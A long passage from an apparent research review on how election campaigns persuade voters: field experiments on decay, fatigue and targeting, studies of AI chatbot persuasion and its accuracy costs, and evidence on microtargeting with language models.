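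Working America used experiments to choose its audience in 2016. In North Carolina, its leaflet about the governor's support for a law restricting transgender people's use of public bathrooms appeared to win over Black voters but put off white voters, so it removed many white voters from its list. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, estimate that such targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition in one state's presidential race, and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race. But their evidence on the retargeted canvassing comes from comparing how voters who did and did not receive a visit changed over time, which is less reliable than random assignment. They warn that the significant results close to election day could be flukes.

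Campaigns can also persuade people months before a general election, but the effect fades. Kalla and Broockman found four experiments, including two of their own, that measured whether early persuasion lasted. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Election and type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Same voters, measured later | Contact near the election |
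|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Ohio, US Senate, canvassing | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| State legislature special election, canvassing | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not measured |

Most of the later estimates are too noisy to show individually that an effect disappeared. Averaging each column, with more weight on the precise studies, gives an effect of 4.1 points at first (standard error 0.8), −0.1 points later (standard error 1.0), and 0.7 points for contact near the election (standard error 1.2). The effect therefore does seem to fade, although the first figure may be too high because researchers are more likely to follow up a campaign that seemed to work.

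The model can explain both why effects fade and why late contact has a weak effect. An early message starts with a large weight that shrinks as other messages join the average, while a late message has a small weight from the start. But this process is too slow to explain the Texas result. The advertisements' effect vanished in a single week, and voters can't have received enough new information in that time to outweigh them, so they probably just forgot the advertisements.

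### Opposing messages

In the Bayesian model, the order of messages makes no difference. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people combine opposing arguments in two sets of experiments, published in 2007 and 2010. The earlier set was about limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people saw it, and competition between arguments changed their effects without eliminating them. This fits the model fairly well, because repeating an argument adds no information.

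The later experiments fit less well. Opposing messages cancelled out when participants received them together, but when days or weeks separated the messages, most participants gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Participants who thought carefully about the messages as they arrived tended instead to stick with their first opinion.

General election campaigns don't persuade best in their final weeks, which may be partly because of what voters know by then. Kalla and Broockman cite research by Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus in which new information about a choice changed people's attitudes, but emphasising one consideration over another had little effect once people had that information. By the end of a long campaign, most messages only emphasise things that voters have already heard.

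### Repetition and fatigue

Diminishing returns mean that each further message adds less than the last. When people are fatigued, hearing the message again leaves them less persuaded than if the sender had stopped. The Bayesian model allows for diminishing returns but not for fatigue, because in the model a message can at worst leave opinion unchanged.

The classic evidence for fatigue comes from Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*. They played people the same message one, three or five times in succession. Agreement rose at first and then fell. In the second experiment, participants also listed their thoughts, and counterarguments became less common and then more common again. Agreement was unrelated to how many of the message's arguments people remembered, so the change in opinion didn't come from memorizing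 them. Claypool and colleagues (2004) describe the usual explanation that moderate repetition gives people more chances to see an argument's merits. They also describe an experiment by Teresa Garcia-Marques and Diane Mackie in which people examined a familiar message less critically than a new one, so repetition may sometimes make weak arguments more acceptable.

Few people hear a campaign message five times in a row. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) varied how often people saw advertisements about distracted driving over nearly two weeks. The advertisements made viewers think more about the subject but also more resistant to being told what to do, and anger grew with each exposure. But the advertisements caused no more fatigue than unrelated messages, and they didn't change attitudes in either direction. People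 can therefore be irritated by a message without turning against its conclusion.

Real campaigns provide little evidence of outright fatigue either. In 2020, Acronym showed each matched voter hundreds of advertisements, which had no clear average effect on turnout. If people had reacted strongly against them, turnout might well have fallen. But the experiment didn't measure whether the advertisements made anybody like Biden less.

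### Decay and accumulation

How long an effect lasts varies a good deal, even between similar messages. In one experiment by Baum and colleagues, people read an article about legalising marijuana in the style of either Fox News or MSNBC, two American channels with opposite political leanings. The Fox article made opinions more conservative by a little over 0.1 SD, and two weeks later the effect was about 0.2 SD. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

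In two further experiments, people chose which of nine technology companies the government should break up. Those who watched an MSNBC video in favour of break-ups chose 0.49 more companies than those who watched a cookery video. A week later, nearly half the effect remained, at 0.23 companies. An article with the Fox logo reduced the number by 0.21 at first, but its effect was close to zero a week later. Baum and colleagues chose issues on which leading figures within each party disagreed, so the results may not apply to an election between two familiar candidates.

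The experiment provided almost no evidence on whether effects add up. Dividing the participants by what they had read in each of two weeks left at most 148 people in any group, and the effect of two Fox articles could have been anything from about −5 to 6 times the effect of one. Even if the second article had as much effect as the first, a streamlined version of the experiment would need about 12,000 participants to detect its effect. In the Bayesian model, a voter with a weak prior gives one message a weight of 1/2 and two messages together a weight of 2/3, so the second adds only a third as much as the first. Detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many participants, or about 109,000.

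The model implies that many new messages together could still move voters who already know a lot. If 20 new messages arrive after 99 others, their combined weight is 20/120, almost 17 times the weight of a single new message. The effect of each additional message falls steeply over the first few messages and then levels off, so effects too small to detect individually could add up almost in proportion to the number of messages. But this holds only if each message contains something new, and campaigns mostly repeat themselves.

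### Loyalty, inattention and forgetting

Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that experiments outside real campaigns overstate persuasion, partly because voters' identities as Democrats or Republicans are not fully active during the experiment. Party loyalty is also hard to shift. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) repeatedly showed people standard messages about the parties without changing which party they identified with, though they acknowledge that a video or a letter is trivial compared with the events that have realigned American voters in the past.

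However, arguments can still persuade people who are attached to a party. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports a large survey experiment with 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants were also told that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position. The messages persuaded them as much as they persuaded participants who weren't told this. The experiment covered policy issues, and party loyalty may matter more when people choose between candidates.

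A message's failure doesn't by itself show why it failed. Druckman points out that researchers often blame partisan bias when the voter may have wanted an accurate opinion but already held a strong one. He recommends changing people's motives experimentally, and cites a study that did this with Republicans before showing them messages about climate change. Those encouraged to be accurate responded more to scientific information, while those encouraged to think about their values responded more to a moral appeal. A similar experiment in the last weeks of a general election would help show why campaign messages fail then. Encouraging accuracy should make the messages work much better if loyalty is the obstacle, but should make little difference if voters already know a great deal.

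Inattention explains why many messages never reach anyone, but effects are small even among people who received them. In the 2020 surveys, effects also differed between familiar and unfamiliar candidates even when people were paying attention, which makes inattention a weaker explanation.

Forgetting explains why early persuasion fades, but not why late contact fails even when researchers measure its effect immediately. Forgetting is also hard to distinguish from the arrival of new messages, since both reduce an effect over time. Researchers could separate them by sending the same message in a quiet month and a busy one, then surveying people after equal intervals. If people are just forgetting, the effect should fade at about the same rate in both months, and a short reminder should restore it. If new information outweighs the message, the effect should fade faster in the busy month.

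Campaigns may also be using the wrong messages. Kalla and Broockman note in Good Authority, a political science site, that the first rigorous experiments on turnout found almost no effect from ordinary reminders. Campaigns then adopted psychological techniques such as social pressure, and the average effect rose from 0.2 to about 2 percentage points. They could find similarly improved methods of persuasion, although getting supporters to vote differs from changing whom people support.

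All the elections in Kalla and Broockman's review were American, and most of the campaigns that took part in such research leaned Democratic. Kalla and Broockman mention studies from Britain and Italy, but those tested visits by the candidates themselves. The four studies of early persuasion all concerned general elections, while every experiment on primaries and ballot measures took place close to the vote, so nobody has tested whether early persuasion lasts in the contests where persuasion works best. If prior information is what limits persuasion, messages should have larger effects in countries where parties are new or change often, because voters learn less from a party label there. The large but very uncertain effect of the Mexican advertisements in 2018 fits this prediction, but one imprecise estimate from municipal elections is too little to test it.

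## How persuasive AI is once people engage with it

The simplest way for a campaign to use a language model is to have it write the posts, emails and advertisements that people write now. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested messages of this kind, which participants read once and couldn't answer. They compared models of very different sizes and gave them the same additional training, so that size would be the main difference. Persuasiveness rose with size, but each increase added less than the one before, so making models of that period bigger was an inefficient way to make their messages more persuasive. The leading commercial models in the comparison, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, are now several generations old. Developers have since improved models in other ways, so the result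 does not establish a limit on how persuasive a newer model's messages can be.

Chatbots can also respond to what people say. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much more persuasive this makes them, as part of three survey experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then read a 200-word message by an AI model, while others discussed the issue with the same model. Conversation moved opinion 2.9 points more than the message did for GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points more for GPT-4.5 (52% more). These figures imply that the message moved opinion by about 7 points.

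*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may be compatible, since detecting a difference of 3 points takes a large sample. In both, a plain written message accounts for most of the persuasive effect, provided people read it carefully.

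### Candidates and a ballot measure

Voters who have already heard a great deal about a choice are a harder test of AI conversation. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with a chatbot arguing for one of two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

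The table shows the difference that emerged between people who talked to chatbots arguing for opposing sides. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were allowed to use facts and evidence.

| Contest | Participants | Gap on the 100-point scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
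| Massachusetts ballot measure, people without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

Each gap combines two shifts in opposite directions, so a chatbot working for one side shifts people by about half the gap. In Canada, the chatbot arguing for Mark Carney moved participants 4.6 points towards him, and the one arguing for Pierre Poilievre moved them 5.2 points the other way.

In the United States, most of the movement came from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, and Harris voters moved about 2.3 points towards Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* swaps these two figures. This is probably a mistake, because the regression Lin and colleagues published shows a larger gap among people who started closer to Trump. Conversations about policy produced a gap of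 about 3.8 points, compared with 1.9 for conversations about the candidates' personal qualities.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) compares these results with an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, and suggests that AI persuasion operates on a different scale. But these results are shifts in ratings, and someone whose preference for Trump falls from 95 to 91 will still vote for him. When Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, the pro-Harris chatbot had raised her support by 2.1 percentage points and the pro-Trump chatbot his by 1.4. That is still more than most advertisements achieve, but by a smaller margin. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift in ratings was "not a huge effect", but substantially bigger than that of traditional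 campaign advertisements.

Views on the ballot measure shifted much more, even among people who held them firmly. Strong opponents who heard the case for legalisation ended up 14.8 points more favourable than a control group, and strong supporters who heard the case against ended up 5.6 points less favourable. The experiment included only 99 strong opponents, so the interval around their shift is wide, from 6 to 24 points.

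Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the initial change in candidate preference remained. They based this estimate on whether the people who had changed most right after the conversation were still the furthest from their original answers. This method is more sensitive than comparing the two groups directly, but it also picks up lasting changes that had nothing to do with the chatbot's arguments. In the direct comparison, the groups differed by 0.7 points, which is about a quarter of the original gap and indistinguishable from zero. In stated votes, the groups still differed by 3.0 percentage points in support for Harris (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but not in support for Trump.

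The evidence on policy issues is firmer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment, the film and the chatbot each still had more than half of their effect after five weeks, so the effects of AI conversations don't seem unusually durable.

### Why facts matter

When the Canadian and Polish chatbots had instructions to argue without facts or evidence, the gap between opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot supporting the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

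Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found a similar result for belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. Earlier experiments had shown that talking to an AI model substantially reduced people's confidence in a conspiracy theory they believed. To find out why, Costello and colleagues removed possible causes one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when they halved the length of the AI's replies. Only forbidding the AI to use factual evidence and argument reduced the effect substantially.

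Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

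The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. The same technique added only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models. An actor with little money could therefore build a chatbot nearly as persuasive as a much more expensive system, at least by the standards of early 2025.

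Telling chatbots to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens. Giving the chatbot information about the participant added less than half a point.

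Chatbots were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because an instruction that produces more claims may also change other things about a conversation. The experiments that removed the facts provide better evidence that the claims had a causal effect.

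### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had an AI model with web access check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose. The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Participants therefore read more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation in the first case and about two in the second.

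The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models may simply make more errors when they have to produce many facts quickly. If so, a chatbot that stuck to accurate but one-sided facts could be just as persuasive, and fact-checking would do little to reduce its influence.

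Readers are poor at noticing the errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The errors may also favour one side. Vargiu and Nai note that in the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model.

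### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured what AI adds by comparing it with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions, and the table gives the results in points on a 100-point scale.

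| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten questions themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, among participants who initially opposed the position, AI persuaded 48% to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

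Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, their effect was 1.0 point larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

The AI lost its lead over coached debaters only when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held some of its conversations to about the debaters' length and speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. In the restricted conversations, the difference between the AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

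The researchers attribute AI's advantage to the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims and the restricted one about 12, and across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness. But their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The restricted AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Skilled people seem to make each claim more persuasive, or to persuade partly by other means.

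The experiment also can't separate the effect of length from that of speed, because the restricted AI had limits on both. The rules also made people reply more slowly than they would have to in practice, because nobody could paste in prepared text and human persuaders couldn't start a reply until the other person had finished. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers might close some of the gap with the AI.

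### What this implies for short posts and advertisements

If AI persuades by supplying more information in the same time, its advantage should shrink in formats that hold little information. A 50-word post holds one or two claims, whoever writes it. Writing quickly doesn't help either, because a copywriter can spend a week on a 30-second advertisement. The restricted AI was still persuasive, at about 10 points, but no more so than an expert.

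The first few claims also appear to produce most of the effect. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points with about three claims per conversation. Unrestricted AI made about twelve times as many claims, but its effect was only about 50% larger. The experiments on conspiracy theories fit this pattern. Shorter replies worked as well as long ones, and there was still an effect when Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message. But that message answered the reasons each participant had just given for the belief, which an ordinary advertisement can't do.

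Averages over many studies also show little difference between AI and people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang's early meta-analysis of 121 experiments found that AI and humans were equally able to influence attitudes and behaviour, though AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 SD in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

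The results behind that average vary a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies and the rest reflects chance. Most of the comparisons used a single written message, and several used GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. The human-made messages that AI was compared with also varied. Nearly half of the participants come from two experiments by Chen and colleagues, who compared a chatbot with professionally made videos, a much higher bar than arguments typed by volunteers.

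When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model type, subject and format together, conversation had an advantage of about half a standard deviation over single messages. But format had no significant effect when they analysed it alone, and they warn that 12 results are too few to support the combined analysis.

These findings can be reconciled with the debating experiments. AI is faster than people who must reply live, but speed gives it no advantage over people who prepare a message or film in advance, because they can take their time and gather as many facts as they like. AI's lead over debaters is therefore weak evidence of how much persuasion it would add for a campaign that would otherwise have run a good film. It is stronger evidence for a campaign that would otherwise have paid people to text voters.

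### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a fourth experiment to test whether AI could get people to give money as well as change their survey answers. They compared it with canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts.

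In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. Signing required going to another website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. A conversation with an AI about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

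The researchers then compared versions of the chatbot and found no sign that those that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. With so few versions, though, the data can't rule out a fairly strong relation. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are −0.5 to 0.6 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second.

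In the second experiment, telling chatbots to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best of eight instructions for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Because even the least effective approach worked well, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suspect the main obstacle is getting people into a conversation at all.

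The effects on opinion were largest among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were largest among those who did. AI seems able to help campaigns both win converts and mobilise supporters, which they have long treated as separate tasks. This limits what saturation can protect against, because a chatbot may still get voters to act on opinions that are too settled to change.

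It is less clear whether this extends to voting. In the American election experiment, chatbots raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, mainly among those not already certain to vote. The Canadian experiment showed no clear overall effect. Lin and colleagues did not check whether anyone voted. Signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is also much easier than going to a polling station weeks later.

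### Whether voters' minds are full

Donald Trump had been a national political figure for nine years when the American experiment took place in late summer 2024. A few minutes of typing with an AI still changed some voters' opinions, so they could be persuaded despite all the messages they had already seen. A referee in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* found the result especially noteworthy because people often assume that opinions of Trump are nearly impossible to change.

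But the size of the shift fits the view that voters already had a great deal of information. The Bayesian model gives a rough estimate of how much. If each chatbot argued for its own end of the 100-point scale, the gap between the two groups is 100 times the weight of one conversation. The American gap of 2.9 points implies a weight of about 3%, so voters already had roughly 34 times as much information as the conversation gave them. In Canada and Poland the weight was about 10%, so they had about nine times as much. For the Massachusetts measure the weight was 23%, so they had only about three times as much.

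Prior knowledge could explain this order if it limits persuasion. But party loyalty would produce much the same order, because it is strong in American presidential elections and matters less in a vote on psychedelic drugs. The Massachusetts figure also leaves out people who started with extreme views, which makes it look larger in comparison with the others. The experiments therefore show that voters can still be persuaded somewhat, and less so in the most familiar contest, but they don't show what limits the persuasion.

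AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is consistent with the decline the model predicts, but AI kept most of its advantage with the better-informed participants.

The American result also contradicts the field experiments less than it first appears to. The interval around Kalla and Broockman's estimate for doorstep conversations in 2016 reached up to 1.7 percentage points. The chatbots' immediate effects on stated votes, 1.4 and 2.1 points, are close to that limit. If only a third of the effect lasts a month, the remaining effect is well inside the interval. Both sets of results could therefore be correct whether a chatbot is somewhat more persuasive than a canvasser or no more persuasive at all.

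All of these experiments also gave AI advantages it would lack in a campaign. Researchers paid people to take part, and those who agree to such a task may be unusually open to it. In Canada, the chatbots had more effect on participants who trusted AI, which suggests that sceptics would be persuaded less even if they agreed to talk. But payment wasn't the only reason people engaged. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven.

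The chatbots also had nobody to contradict them, because each American participant talked to either the pro-Harris chatbot or the pro-Trump one. Vargiu and Nai point out that in a real election, many conflicting messages compete for attention and people can ignore the ones they dislike. An experiment could test how much the lack of contradiction matters by having each participant talk to the opposing chatbot a few days later.

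Most of the large figures also come from questions asked immediately after the conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues re-contacted people who had discussed policy questions with an AI or a human 5 to 10 months before. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead was therefore down to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a second gift about four and a half months later. People may talk to chatbots far more often than they meet a canvasser, but whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect is untested.

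## What personalisation adds

Campaigns have long sent different messages to different voters. Microtargeting means choosing or writing those messages using data about individuals or small groups. It became notorious when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted of exploiting voters' psychological weaknesses. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) say in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that the firm probably exaggerated, but a language model can now write a separate message for every voter at very little cost.

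Personalisation can mean three things. Selection means choosing the existing message that works best for a group, such as an advertisement about health care for pensioners. Tailored writing means producing a new message from data about the reader. Adaptation means responding to what someone says during a conversation, which a chatbot can do without knowing anything about the person beforehand. Researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. All three differ from deciding whom to contact, which was the purpose of the list-targeted ads that Meta removed from some users' feeds in 2020.

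### The right comparison

A campaign with no data about voters would show everyone its best single message. The gain from personalisation is therefore the effect of the personalised message minus the effect of that single message.

Suppose half of a campaign's audience is young and half is old, and the campaign has one advertisement about jobs and another about health care. The table gives invented effects in percentage points.

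| How the groups respond | Advertisement | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarly | Jobs | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| | Health care | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| | Better one for each group | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Very differently | Jobs | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| | Health care | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| | Better one for each group | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Targeting adds 0.1 points to the effect of the jobs advertisement if the groups respond similarly, and 2 points if they respond very differently. It also helps only if each group responds better to a different advertisement. If the jobs advertisement worked better for both, the campaign would show it to everyone and targeting would add nothing, even if the advertisement moved the young much more than the old.

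Other comparisons exaggerate the gain from personalisation. When the groups respond very differently, the gain is 6 points over no advertisement and 4.5 points over mismatched advertisements, where the young see the one about health care and the old see the one about jobs.

Real voters seem closer to the first case. As Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) points out in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, political advertisements tend to affect different people about equally, which leaves little for targeting to exploit.

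### Choosing among existing advertisements

In a 2023 study, which MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, Ben Tappin and colleagues showed more than 23,000 people one of many video advertisements about either an immigration bill or universal basic income. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then showed over 5,000 new participants the advertisement the model chose for them, the best single advertisement, or a random one. This is the right comparison for measuring what personalisation adds.

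Choosing each person's advertisement by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing further. The gain varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

If the 70% gain applied to Kalla and Broockman's best guess of 0.13 points for late campaign contact, targeting would win only about one more voter for every 1,100 contacts. This method doesn't need a language model, so campaigns could achieve much of the gain without generative AI. Their main obstacle is a lack of feedback. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling products can see who bought them and improve its targeting, whereas a campaign rarely finds out whose mind it changed.

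### Messages written from personal data

The first experiments on AI-tailored writing seemed to show that tailoring worked. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or moral values. Participants tended to prefer the messages that matched them. For example, more extraverted people rated an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts more highly and were willing to pay more for the phone.

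In that test, each participant saw several advertisements and could compare them. When Matz and colleagues showed 320 people only one version of each message, matched messages still got better ratings, but they no longer had a significant effect on how much people would pay for a phone or donate to a politician. Most of the comparisons were between matched messages and messages written for a different type of person. The last study did use generic advertisements for comparison, and Matz and colleagues count it as further evidence for personalisation, but it only tested advertisements for trainers and a weekend in Rome.

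Simchon and colleagues asked British participants to rate how persuasive they found ten political advertisements. Participants gave slightly lower ratings when an advertisement's appeal to openness (a liking for new experiences) was further from their own level of that trait. This relationship was less than half as strong for advertisements rewritten by ChatGPT as for real Facebook ones, and it was not statistically significant for those rewritten by GPT-3. The researchers calculate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2.5% of people, counting anyone who rates an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded. But people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. The researchers cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, which means the ratings account for about a sixth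 of the variation in those outcomes.

The advantage of matched advertisements doesn't seem to depend on people being unaware of the targeting. In three further studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to personality-matched political advertisements, and the advantage remained (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

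Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured opinions on the issues themselves, in a much larger sample of 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote some participants a 200-word message based on their age, party and other characteristics. Others read a message written for somebody with different characteristics, or the most persuasive message GPT-4 could write for a general audience. The table shows how many percentage points each type of message moved opinion.

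| Issue | Written for the reader | Written for someone else | Written for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The NATO results show how much the comparison matters. The tailored message looks very effective compared with one written for someone else, but a general message written for everyone beat both. On average, tailoring did 1.4 points worse than the general message. That difference could be due to chance (P = 0.23), but the 95% interval of about −3.6 to 0.8 makes a large benefit unlikely. Tailoring to more characteristics didn't clearly help either.

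Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that tailoring showed no clear benefit because the best arguments may appeal to most people. GPT-4's tailored messages may also have relied on crude stereotypes of each group. Argyle and colleagues had a similar result, with AI moving opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points whether or not the messages were customised.

### Personal data in conversation

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns* raised the possibility that personalisation would help more in a conversation than in a single message. The best-known evidence for this is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation.

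With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties. That corresponds to 81% higher odds of the participant agreeing more with the opponent after the debate (interval 26% to 161%). Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

The effect of personalisation is the difference between GPT-4 with personal information and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported a significant difference (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the difference as 49% higher odds with personalisation, with an interval from −3% to 128% (P = 0.07). The experiment was too small to show whether personalisation has a large benefit or none.

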